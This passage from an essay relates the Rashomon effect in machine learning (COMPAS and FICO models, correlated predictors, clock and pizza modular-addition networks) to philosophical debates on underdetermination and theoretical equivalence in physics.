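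The score was the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, or end point, of the tree. With a tolerance of 10% of the best score, there were about 265,000 good trees for 6,907 COMPAS records and about 81,000 for 10,459 loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Monk2, an artificial data set with 169 examples, had about 100 million. The voting records of 435 members of the US Congress had only one, even with a tolerance of 15%.

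These counts depend heavily on the settings. When Xin and colleagues halved the penalty and raised the tolerance to 15%, the number for COMPAS rose to about a trillion. Some of the trees also make identical predictions, because a tree that tests age and then previous convictions can sort people into the same groups as one that tests them in the opposite order. Semenova and colleagues define a version of the Rashomon ratio that counts models with identical predictions only once.

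The models in a large Rashomon set can still agree on some questions. In survey data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, the variables recording how often people went to bars were the most important in every good tree, so an analyst could safely report that finding without choosing among the trees.

The largest differences may appear between models from different families. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) fits several kinds of model to the FICO data to predict who would default on a loan. The table gives the accuracy of four of them and their reliance on three variables.

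| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk estimate | Reliance on credit inquiries in last six months | Reliance on share of revolving credit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

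The models' accuracies differ by less than the variation between test samples, which was about 0.02. Yet scrambling the share of revolving credit used raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% and has no effect on that of the additive model. The additive model's predictions may still depend on how indebted people are, because other variables may carry much of the same information.

### Two predictors that almost always move together

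Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives correlated predictors as a simple illustration of the Rashomon effect. We can work out a case exactly. Suppose two predictors, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + e

where e is random noise with a variance of 1, unrelated to the predictors. The true coefficients are (1, 1), and the true equation has an expected squared error of 1.00, all of it due to noise.

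A model with coefficients (2, 0) predicts 2x₁ and ignores x₂. Its error is y − 2x₁ = (x₂ − x₁) + e. The variance of x₂ − x₁ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the expected squared error is 1.02. By symmetry, the model (0, 2) has the same expected squared error.

Detecting this difference takes a fairly large test set. On a single case, the squared error of (2, 0) exceeds that of the true equation by d² + 2de, where d = x₂ − x₁. If the variables are normally distributed, this quantity has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.284. Its average over n cases has a standard error of 0.284/√n, and 0.02 is twice this standard error when n is about 800. With fewer cases, we would often be unable to tell (2, 0) or (0, 2) from the truth by their test errors. Since (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same expected error, no number of such cases would give us a reason to prefer one to the other.

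But suppose someone raises x₁ by one unit without changing x₂, and the true equation describes the result. The outcome would rise by 1, whereas the model (2, 0) predicts a rise of 2 and (0, 2) predicts no change. Their reliance on x₁ also differs, at about 8.8 for (2, 0), 3 for the true equation and 1 for (0, 2).

The Rashomon set for ε = 0.02 contains many other pairs of coefficients. The sum of each pair is between about 1.86 and 2.14, but the difference can be anything from −2 to 2. The data therefore determine the combined effect of the predictors quite precisely but barely constrain how much of it is due to each.

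### Why there are so many good models

Parikh divides the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural. The statistical causes are small samples and noise, which let many models fit about equally well even if only one would be best with unlimited data. This corresponds to transient underdetermination, since more data of the same kind would show which model is best.

Parikh's claim that this kind of multiplicity vanishes with infinite data is true only if the tolerance shrinks as the data accumulate. With 800 or more cases we can begin to tell (2, 0) from the true equation, but if we keep ε at 0.02, (2, 0) will stay in the Rashomon set however much data we collect. Marx and colleagues recommend choosing ε so that the set is likely to include the model that will do best in use, and such a tolerance would shrink as the data grew. Other analysts choose ε because they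 don't mind losing a little accuracy. A large Rashomon set indicates ignorance under the first approach, but not necessarily under the second.

Structural causes persist however much data of the same kind we collect. One is that important facts went unrecorded. Suppose half of a group of patients chose to take a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. We do not know how many of the first half would have recovered without the drug, or how many of the second half with it. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%, and if nobody had, anywhere from 20% to 70%. The drug's average effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 40 percentage points to a gain of 60. Adding a million more patients who chose for themselves would not narrow this range, but randomly assigning the drug would.

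Economists call such an effect partially identified, because the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Parikh argues that partial identification is the special case of the Rashomon effect in which ε is zero and the models remain tied even with unlimited data. Causal structure can be ambiguous in the same way. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X and Z are unrelated among cases with the same value of Y. The same is true if Y affects both X and Z. We can't tell these structures apart from correlations alone, but in an experiment that changes X, Z would change only under the first.

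Most structural multiplicity is not permanent underdetermination in the philosophers' sense, because new kinds of evidence, such as a randomised trial, could break the tie. Parikh's distinction concerns whether more of the same data would help, while the philosophers' distinction concerns whether any evidence would. Theories of the drifting universe or of cosmic topology differ from the drug example because no other kind of experiment is available.

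Parikh also classifies the many low points that a network's loss can have as structural. Some of these differ only in how the neurons are labelled. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. No evidence could distinguish these arrangements, but they don't conflict with each other.

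Procedural causes of multiplicity come from the modeller's methods. Even when one model would be best, a training run may stop early or its result may depend on the random starting point. Modellers may also exclude the best model when they restrict the class of models, for example to keep them simple. In the 100-case example, if we let the classifier use the product of the two variables as well as the variables themselves, it can classify all 100 cases correctly, and the four-way tie disappears without new evidence. This kind of multiplicity is neither transient nor permanent underdetermination, since the evidence may already favour a model that nobody has fitted.

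### Near-ties and empirical equivalence

Empirically equivalent theories, such as Newton's theories of a resting and a drifting universe, make the same predictions, but members of a Rashomon set need only have similar scores. The four classifiers in the 100-case example have identical scores, yet any two of them make opposite predictions for half the cases.

Under squared error, similar scores are more closely linked to similar predictions. Let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with input x. The expected squared error of any model f is the noise variance plus the average of (f(x) − m(x))². If the class contains m, every model in the Rashomon set has an average squared distance of at most ε from m, so any two models in the set have an average squared distance of at most 4ε from each other. The models (2, 0) and (0, 2) are exactly this far apart, since their predictions differ by 2(x₁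 − x₂), whose average square is 0.08. A near-tie in squared error therefore means that the models' predictions nearly agree on average over cases like those in the data, but it doesn't limit how much they can disagree about a case in which x₁ rises alone.

A philosopher would count that case among the possible observations, even if it never occurs in the data. By this standard, most members of a Rashomon set are not empirically equivalent, and further evidence could in principle distinguish them. The Rashomon effect is common partly because it requires much less than empirical equivalence.

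A second difference is that modellers choose the class of models before they count. Xin and colleagues could search all small trees on twelve features because they had defined that class, but philosophers have no list of all possible theories of heredity. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the Rashomon effect and criticised much of the formal work for considering only one class of models, one prepared data set and differences in loss. Developers also choose which data to collect, how to clean them and how to judge the result, and each choice can change the model. Including these choices would enlarge the set of rival models but make it harder to define and impossible to search completely.

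The chosen class of models may not contain the true one. Fisher and colleagues say we may hope that some well-performing models work like the process that produced the data, at least in how much they rely on a given variable. They needed such an assumption when they studied how much the commercial COMPAS score relied on race and sex. They could not inspect the company's model, so they fitted a broad class of models to predict its scores. The range of reliance they found includes that of the company's model only if the class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on race and sex to the same degree.

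The models being compared also usually share their input variables. Every tree that Xin and colleagues counted for COMPAS uses some of the same twelve features, which cover sex, age and criminal record. The trees differ in which features they use and in what order, but none introduces a new quantity, as general relativity did with the curvature of spacetime. A Rashomon set like this contains many models based on one choice of variables, so it cannot show how many other choices would work as well.

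Neural networks come closer to that question because they form intermediate features of their own. Parikh describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to be accurate while relying on different concepts. One model recognised tigers by concepts such as "orange" and "stripes", another by "stalker" and "hunter", and another by "jungle" and "bush". The models were similar in their early layers and diverged in the later ones. These differences are real, but the researchers trained for them deliberately and had the networks use concepts that people understand. The experiment therefore does not show how often networks would develop different concepts without such training, or concepts for which we have no words.

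### Machines as a source of rivals

The COMPAS trees meet only part of Kitcher's demand for an actual rival explanation. Anyone can print out one of the 265,000 trees and work out its predictions without consulting the best tree, so it is an actual rival and not parasitic in the way that Kukla's artificial rivals are. But a tree that predicts rearrest from age and previous convictions does not explain why people are arrested. Breiman warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. The model becomes a rival explanation only if somebody adds the claim that its variables and steps correspond to causes in the world. With that claim added, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are rival explanations, and one experiment on x₁ could refute both.

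Enumeration also does little to uncover alternatives that nobody has conceived, because people must first define the class of models to enumerate. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky propose a search that depends less on human imagination. They focus on theories that fit the existing evidence but make different predictions about what we have not yet observed, and set aside holist underdetermination and theories that are exactly empirically equivalent.

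The method uses a generative adversarial network, which is two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial observations, and the discriminator estimates whether each observation it receives is real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. If training succeeds, the artificial observations follow the same distribution as the real ones but include cases scientists have not seen. Scientists would then try to build theories that also account for these cases. Spelda and Stritecky expect that the cases will at worst agree with current theories, and at best help to rule out alternatives before anyone has thought of them. They present this as a defence of scientific realism, since a theory that survived such a search would be less exposed to unconceived rivals.

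They acknowledge two practical weaknesses. Generators often copy the training data or repeat a narrow range of examples, which would leave other possibilities unexplored. Large programs have too many execution paths for anyone to test more than a small fraction, so scientists would have to check the results against what they know of the subject.

A more basic difficulty is that the generator is itself a fitted model, so other generators could match the same observations about equally well and produce different cases beyond them. Spelda and Stritecky suggest trying different starting points and network designs to reach more of the possibilities, but that would also produce the disagreements Breiman found when he retrained his small network. An artificial observation can prompt scientists to look for something they had not considered, but it cannot count against a theory until somebody observes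 the real thing. It is also not an alternative theory, so a human scientist would still have to think of one that explains it.

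## The view that the rivals are one theory in different notation

The philosophers' list of rival theories and the statisticians' counts of good models would both shrink if some of the rivals were the same theory in different words. Quine gave an extreme example in 1975. Suppose we exchange the words "electron" and "molecule" in every physics book. The new books contradict the old ones, since they state that electrons consist of atoms, but they make the same predictions. The two words have only traded meanings, so the claims about the world are the same and the new books don't contain a rival to modern physics.

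In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that every well-established example of empirically equivalent theories is open to the same suspicion, though few are as obvious. To judge whether he is right, we need a test for whether two formulations make the same claims.

### Tests of equivalence

The strictest test is logical equivalence, which requires two theories to have the same vocabulary and the same consequences. This test is too strict for Quine's example, because the old and new books contradict each other when read literally. Quine proposed that two formulations express one theory if they make the same predictions and we can reinterpret the terms of one so that it becomes logically equivalent to the other.

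The philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a similar test, definitional equivalence, in the 1970s. We add to each theory definitions of the other's terms, then check whether the two enlarged theories have the same consequences. Suppose one theory of how numbers are ordered uses only "<" and another uses only "≤". We add to the first that x ≤ y means "x < y or x = y", and to the second that x < y means "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". If the enlarged theories have the same consequences, the originals were definitionally equivalent. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) explains that later work found flaws in Quine's version, and that repairing them turns it into Glymour's.

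Even Glymour's test, definitional equivalence, can separate theories that seem to be the same. We can describe plane geometry with points alone, or with points and lines. Lines add nothing new, since any two points fix one, but Glymour's definitions can't introduce new kinds of object, only new terms for objects a theory already has. Morita equivalence, a looser test, allows new kinds of object if we construct them from the old ones. In *Morita Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson (2015) use it to argue that definitional equivalence is too strict and that categorical equivalence, a still looser test, is too liberal.

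All these tests except the last were designed for theories written in formal logic, and physicists rarely write theories that way. Glymour therefore compared the situations that two theories allow, such as possible histories of the solar system. If the theories are equivalent, each situation in one should convert into exactly one situation in the other, and back again. He applied this test to two versions of Newtonian gravity, one with a gravitational force and one with curved spacetime. Each force description converts into a single curvature description, but several force descriptions convert into the same one, so the conversion back is not unique. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

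Weatherall noticed that, by this reasoning, two versions of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably would also count as different theories. One describes electric and magnetic fields, and the other describes potentials, such as voltage. Adding 5 volts to every point in a circuit changes no current, because only differences in voltage have effects. Many sets of potentials therefore correspond to the same fields, and physicists regard those potentials as descriptions of the same situation.

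Categorical equivalence, which Hans Halvorson and Weatherall developed, takes such judgements into account. It represents a theory as a collection of situations with arrows between them, where an arrow can mean that two situations are physically the same. A conversion between theories must match the arrows between any two situations one to one, and it must reach every situation in the other theory or an equivalent of it. Someone who converts potentials into a field and back may end up with different potentials, as long as an arrow connects them to the original ones. By this test, the two versions of electromagnetism are equivalent if we include the arrows between interchangeable potentials, but not otherwise. The same goes for the two versions of Newtonian gravity, so Glymour and Norton can disagree about that case without either making a mathematical error.

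*Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks these tests from strict to loose as logical, definitional, Morita and categorical. None is sufficient on its own because, as the philosopher Lawrence Sklar pointed out, two theories can have the same form but be about different things. For example, the same mathematics describes the position of a pollen grain jostled by water and the price of a share, and we can translate one theory into the other by replacing "position" with "price". Equivalence therefore also requires that the translation preserve the theories' predictions.

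Whether two theories make the same predictions can depend on which measurements we consider. Fields and potentials predict the same motions for charged particles that obey classical physics. But in quantum mechanics, the potential can measurably affect a particle passing through a region where the fields are zero.

### A settled case and a disputed one

In the 1920s physicists had two theories of the atom that looked nothing alike. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan represented measurable quantities, such as energy, by infinite tables of numbers called matrices. Erwin Schrödinger represented the state of a particle by a wave, ψ. To translate between them, we choose an endless list of standard waves φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and write the particle's wave as a mixture:

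ψ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + c₃φ₃ + …

The list of numbers c₁, c₂, c₃, … contains all the information in the wave, much as the strengths of its pure tones determine a musical sound. In wave mechanics, a quantity such as energy corresponds to an operation on waves. If we apply the operation to φₙ and write the result as a mixture of the standard waves, the amount of φₘ in it is the number in row m and column n of a matrix. We can also reconstruct the wave from the numbers. John von Neumann gave an influential argument that the two theories are equivalent, and physicists now treat them as two ways of writing quantum mechanics.

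Norton cautions that the history was more complicated, and that the translation loses nothing only if we start with a rich enough version of matrix mechanics. Formal tests did not settle the matter either. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), Weatherall observes that nobody had yet applied the categorical test to this case, arguably because it is unclear which collection of situations should represent each theory.

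Two versions of classical mechanics are harder to classify. Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method starts from its position x and velocity v, and William Rowan Hamilton's from its position and momentum p:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

Lagrange's and Hamilton's theories both give a mass m on a spring of stiffness k the acceleration −kx/m at displacement x, and the rule p = mv converts the variables of one into those of the other. Jill North argued in 2009 that the theories are not equivalent, though they seem to differ only in notation, and that Hamilton's attributes less structure to the world. In 2013 Erik Curiel agreed that they are not equivalent but argued that Lagrange's has less structure. Thomas Barrett replied in 2014 that the structures North and Curiel had in mind cannot be ranked.

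In 2017 Barrett showed that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are categorically equivalent on one natural way of defining them, but inequivalent if we define them as North or Curiel does. Weatherall concludes that the dispute is about what those names should stand for. We can use the mathematics to locate the disagreement precisely but not to resolve it, because we have to decide what each theory's content is before we can test whether the two have the same content.

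### Norton's argument from short proofs

Norton's argument does not depend on which of these tests we choose. He asks how we could know that two theories make all the same predictions. A theory like Newton's has endless consequences, so nobody can list them all. A proof that the predictions match has to describe each theory's consequences indirectly, and the only practical way to do that is through the theory's central concepts, such as force and mass in Newton's. If the proof is short enough for a journal article, the two sets of concepts are probably very similar.

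If we can convert the concepts of two rival theories into each other without loss, as in wave and matrix mechanics, the theories are probably variants of one theory. If one theory has a part left over, that part probably represents nothing real, because the other theory makes the same predictions without it.

Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether illustrates the second possibility. Lorentz thought that light travelled through a medium, the ether, and that motion through it slowed clocks and shortened measuring rods. Einstein's special relativity predicts the same readings without an ether. Lorentz's theory, suitably adjusted, needs a true state of rest, but any steady motion could equally be that state, and no observation favours one over another. Most physicists decided that there was no such state. Lorentz kept believing in it, and Norton accepts that logic did not force him to stop. Norton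 argues only that we can never rule out that such theories are variants of one theory.

Norton treats Kukla's artificial rivals differently. Someone who claims that a theory's observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false denies the part that generates the predictions, rather than removing an idle part. Norton compares this claim to the belief that the world began in 4004 BC complete with fossils. We would need ordinary geology to work out which fossils to expect, and those fossils are good evidence for the ancient past that the belief rules out.

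In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) examine the general strategy of denying that rival theories are distinct, and note that an argument adapted from Norton's would make this the default reply to every example. That seems too strong, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we have no guarantee of finding a formulation that keeps what two rivals share and drops the rest. In cosmic topology, it is also hard to regard a theory in which the universe wraps around on itself and one in which it does not as the same theory in two notations. Norton admits he is less sure about that example and sets it aside as contrived, but Belot's later version concerns the kind of universe we probably live in.

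The argument also does not apply to pairs of theories whose equivalence nobody can prove. It weakens the case that underdetermination is everywhere, because that case rests on a handful of proven examples, but it does not show that underdetermination is rare.

A more basic difficulty for fitted models is that Norton assumes nobody can list a theory's consequences. If a model has a limited number of possible inputs, a computer can check its output for every one. We can therefore find that two such models agree on every case without comparing their internal workings. Agreement found this way is no evidence that the models work similarly, so we have to examine their internal workings to find out.

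### False multiplicity in networks

Some of the differences between networks are as empty as Quine's exchange of words. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ) + c

Here wᵢ and bᵢ determine what unit i responds to, σ is a fixed function that turns this into an activation, and aᵢ is the unit's weight in the output. Swapping units, which Parikh counts among the structural causes of multiplicity, only reorders the terms of this sum, so a network with n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent weight settings.

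Many networks use rectified linear units, for which σ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any positive number r, σ(rz) = rσ(z). We can therefore double wᵢ and bᵢ and halve aᵢ without changing any output. Since r can be any positive number, each unit adds infinitely many more equivalent settings. Units with a different σ may not have this freedom. (In some models we can also rotate the hidden variables, which matters for identifiability.)

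Researchers can remove this false multiplicity by aligning two networks before comparing them. They rescale each unit to a standard size, for example so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1. They then measure the similarity between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Standard algorithms find this pairing without trying all n! orders. If the weights now match, the networks differed only in the order and scale of their units. Reordering inflates the number of good networks but has little effect on the Rashomon ratio, because it multiplies the number of bad networks too.

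Alignment does not remove every difference between networks that compute the same function. Consider two networks of two rectified linear units each:

f(x) = σ(x − 1) − σ(1 − x)

g(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x) − 1

The networks f and g both output x − 1 for every input x, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But the units of f switch on or off at x = 1 and those of g at x = 0, and reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change where they switch. Disabling one unit in each network would therefore give different results. Whether f and g count as one model depends on whether we are interested in the function or in the steps used to compute it.

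Other pairs of networks compute different functions but score about equally well on the available data. Alignment does not remove these differences, which are the ones that could matter for prediction.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined small networks in enough detail to test whether they work in the same way. They trained the networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. We do the same with 12 when we work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and the trained networks answered them correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that some used a different algorithm from others.

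Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers, a and b, on a circle at angles wa and wb, where w is 2π/59 times a whole number that the network settles on in training. The clock algorithm adds the angles, as the hand of a clock does. This requires multiplication, because

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

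The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The line from the centre through the midpoint gives half the summed angle, or the direction opposite to it. The network doubles this angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values and without multiplying a by b. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the sums. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still produce weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w. When Zhong and colleagues left one of these networks with a single circle, its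 accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

The pizza formula fitted this network's scores much better than the clock formula did, accounting for about 99% of the variation for each isolated circle, compared with about 75%. The network had a fixed form of attention, the step that sets how much weight each input gets. In a network that could learn its attention, the score of the right answer did not depend on a − b in this way. As the researchers gradually increased attention, the trained networks shifted from pizza to clock.

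The two algorithms are empirically equivalent if only their final answers count as predictions, but not if their scores count too, because only the pizza algorithm gives low scores for nearly opposite numbers. Either way, the networks seemed to be a clear case of learning the same task from the same data by different methods.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups.

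The theorem does not directly help with 59, which is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that neurons respond to groups of numbers that are close together once we list the numbers in a suitable order. A neuron whose response rises and falls 17 times between 0 and 58 looks irregular in the usual order. If we count in sevens instead, subtracting 59 whenever we pass 58, its response rises and falls only once, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. After this kind of reordering, neurons from clock and pizza networks look alike. Several neurons with different rhythms together single out the right answer, as the remainders do in the theorem. McCracken and colleagues say the networks differ in the way that two programs do when they search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

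This argument accepts that clocks and pizzas differ in their details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the supposed clock networks are not clocks. They downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped the neurons in each by rhythm. In both networks, two numbers were enough to describe over 99% of the variation in a group's responses, and the plotted responses formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They also proved that the clock's circle cannot appear at this stage if each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and treats the two inputs alike, and found that hundreds of trained networks came close to meeting these conditions.

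The match was not perfect. Networks with fixed and learned attention differed by 0.034 on a measure of how their neurons' strongest responses were distributed. This difference was statistically significant, though much smaller than the difference of at least 0.17 between each of them and a third design that receives a and b side by side. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also responded weakly to the term that the clock algorithm computes. One of Zhong and colleagues' own measures separated the two kinds of network more strongly, though not in every case.

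Researchers still use the distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested a new set of networks for the pizza algorithm and found that the right answer's score barely depended on a − b in any of them. It also warns that the two formulas overlap so much that a good fit to one does not rule out the other. Zhong and colleagues had also found networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles, and left them for later study. The 2025 papers make a strong case that the two most famous rival algorithms are much more alike than they first appeared, but the claim that every network learns the same solution goes further than that.

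We can apply the philosophers' tests to the third design. Its neurons record the positions of a and b separately, which takes four numbers and gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the pizza's disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc as a version of the torus. But the conversion loses information. From a midpoint we can work out which two points produced it, unless they are exactly opposite, but not which was a and which was b. Because the conversion is many-to-one, the two representations would be inequivalent under Glymour's test. Whether to regard 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same question is the same choice that physicists make about potentials. If we do, as addition allows, the conversion loses nothing relevant and the representations are equivalent.

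### Whether a loose standard proves too much

Anyone free to choose the level of description can make any two models equivalent. For example, the description "something that adds and takes the remainder" fits both a printed table of the answers and every network that answers all 3,481 questions correctly.

Philosophers have raised a similar objection to categorical equivalence. Weatherall's example compares giraffes with groups, which are a kind of algebraic structure. Since the test compares only the pattern of arrows, a collection of giraffes would pass as equivalent to the groups if we drew arrows between the giraffes in the same pattern. The philosopher Laurenz Hudetz proposed to block such cases by requiring an explicit definition of each object in terms of its counterpart. This excludes the giraffes because, although we can define a field in terms of potentials, we can't define a giraffe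 in terms of a group.

Weatherall thinks the arrows sometimes, but not always, contain more information than the objection assumes. Many universes allowed by general relativity have no symmetries, and we could exchange two of them without disturbing any arrow. He concludes that passing the categorical test is plausibly necessary for two theories to be equivalent, but not sufficient.

Hudetz's requirement also works for networks. To show that two networks use the same algorithm, a researcher should give a rule that turns the internal quantities of one into those of the other, as adding positions turns the torus into the disc. No such rule would produce a network's waves from its right answers alone. The shared description should also exclude some models that answer correctly. McCracken and colleagues' description excludes a table of answers, which has no neurons that respond in waves. It also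 led them to predict that the number of different rhythms would grow only with the logarithm of the number we divide by, and their networks closely fitted this prediction.

Even an informative shared description can omit a difference that matters for some purpose. Two programs that search a graph in the same order may need very different amounts of memory. Even if every network that learns the task works with approximate remainders, someone predicting which sums a network will get wrong after damage has reason to care whether its scores weaken for nearly opposite numbers.

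## The view that further evidence will show one model to be better

Laudan and Leplin argued in 1991 that rival theories which make the same predictions now may not always do so, and that evidence can favour one of them even while they do. They allowed that such rivals may disagree about the world, whereas Norton argues that rivals which always make the same predictions are probably one theory. Researchers can often test whether fitted models will keep agreeing by changing the conditions and seeing which models fail.

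### Why a tie may be temporary

Singh (2022) sets out the three premises of the first argument in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*. First, what people can observe depends on their knowledge and instruments. Before microscopes, for example, nobody could check a claim about bacteria by looking. Second, theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, as Duhem had stressed. Third, scientists keep discarding old assumptions and adding new ones. A theory's observable consequences therefore change over time. A finding that two theories share all of these consequences, and so are empirically equivalent, holds only for the science of its day, and the theories may differ in fifty years.

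An old argument about the shape of the Earth, which Magnus (2005) discusses in *Background Theories and Total Science*, shows how further evidence can break such a tie. Someone on the shore can see a distant ship's mast when its hull is out of sight. We should expect this if the Earth is round and light travels in straight lines, but also if the Earth is flat and light curves slightly downward, so that light from the hull hits the water before it reaches the shore. The two combinations are tied as long as nobody knows how light travels. If an independent experiment shows that light travels straight, the tie is broken, because on a flat Earth the hull would then stay in view.

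Earman objected that this only moves the problem, because the claim that light travels straight also goes beyond the evidence. If we may question that claim, the evidence still can't decide between a round Earth with straight light and a flat Earth with sagging light. Forbidding the question would be dogmatic. Magnus replied that scientists can hold a background theory fixed in one investigation and question it in another. Believers in a flat Earth also might not be able to find a workable substitute for ordinary optics. Much else in physics is connected to the assumption of straight light, and a change large enough to hide the hull might cause errors everywhere else.

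Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept Laudan and Leplin's reasoning but think it proves less than they claimed. It shows that science has tools that may eventually break a tie between theories, but not that they will. Cosmic topology is a hard case, because better telescopes could not gather the missing evidence. A new background theory might help, such as a well-tested account of the early universe that implied one particular overall shape for space.

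### Evidence that a theory does not predict

Laudan and Leplin's second argument is that theories with the same predictions can differ in how well the evidence supports them. They deny that the evidence for a theory consists only of its true predictions.

Some true predictions give no support to the theory they follow from. Singh retells a deliberately odd example in which someone believes that regularly reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. A thousand boys read scripture from the age of seven, and nine years later a medical examination finds that all of them have reached puberty. The theory predicted this result, but the boys would have reached puberty without the reading.

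A theory can also gain support from results that it does not predict. According to the theory of continental drift, every region of the Earth's surface once lay at a different latitude and longitude. It follows that regional climates used to be different, and that the magnetism in old iron-bearing rocks is out of line with the Earth's present magnetic pole. Finding this misaligned magnetism therefore supports continental drift, and through it the claim about past climates, even though that claim alone does not predict the rocks' magnetism.

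A small calculation shows how this could separate two rivals. Imagine a second hypothesis on which climates never changed, but which matches the first in all its predictions about fossils and sediments. Drift is impossible on the second hypothesis, since drift implies that climates changed. Suppose that on the first it has a probability of one half, and that misaligned rocks have a probability of 0.9 if the continents drifted and 0.3 if they did not. The probability of finding misaligned rocks is then

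0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

if climates changed, and 0.3 if they never did. Finding the rocks doubles the odds in favour of changed climates, although neither hypothesis predicted them.

Belot's point about permanent ties still holds, because it concerns rivals that do not differ in the probability they assign to any possible observation. Laudan and Leplin's argument applies to rivals that make the same predictions but are connected differently to the rest of what we know.

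In physics, the best-known target for this argument is a claim by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which Acuña discusses in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*. Reichenbach held that any theory about the geometry of space has a rival with a different geometry, in which a "universal force" distorts all measuring instruments alike and so escapes detection. Richard Boyd replied in 1973 that our evidence counts against the rival, even though none of its predictions fail, because the known forces arise from matter or its motion and this one would not. Norton compared universal forces to fairies at the bottom of the garden who always hide on the other side of the tree. Acuña agrees, but adds that future findings might give physicists good reason to accept a universal force.

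Acuña also applies the argument to two theories that scientists actually held. In *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory* (2013), he argues that empirical evidence favours Einstein's theory over Lorentz's, even though the two theories make the same predictions. Most earlier writers had appealed to the simplicity or elegance of Einstein's theory instead.

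### Larger packages and new rivals

Both arguments rely on something outside the two theories, either a new auxiliary assumption or a more general theory that supports one of them. In *Empirical Equivalence, Underdetermination, and Systems of the World*, Hoefer and Rosenberg (1994) responded by treating underdetermination as a relation between "systems of the world", which leave nothing outside them because each accounts for every past, present and future observation. If two incompatible systems both did this, no later discovery could favor one over the other. Hoefer and Rosenberg accept Laudan and Leplin's solution for ordinary theories.

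This reply no longer concerns a choice anybody faces. Magnus points out that investigators always question some things while taking others for granted. Even a single scientist's beliefs may not form a system, since a physicist may accept both relativity and quantum mechanics although the two are inconsistent. Observations would also be part of the system, so there would be nothing left to compare it with. Acuña adds that we could never know that we had a complete system, since a new kind of phenomenon might turn up that it did not cover. Two perfect systems may still be possible, but that mere possibility gives us little reason to doubt any particular theory we hold now.

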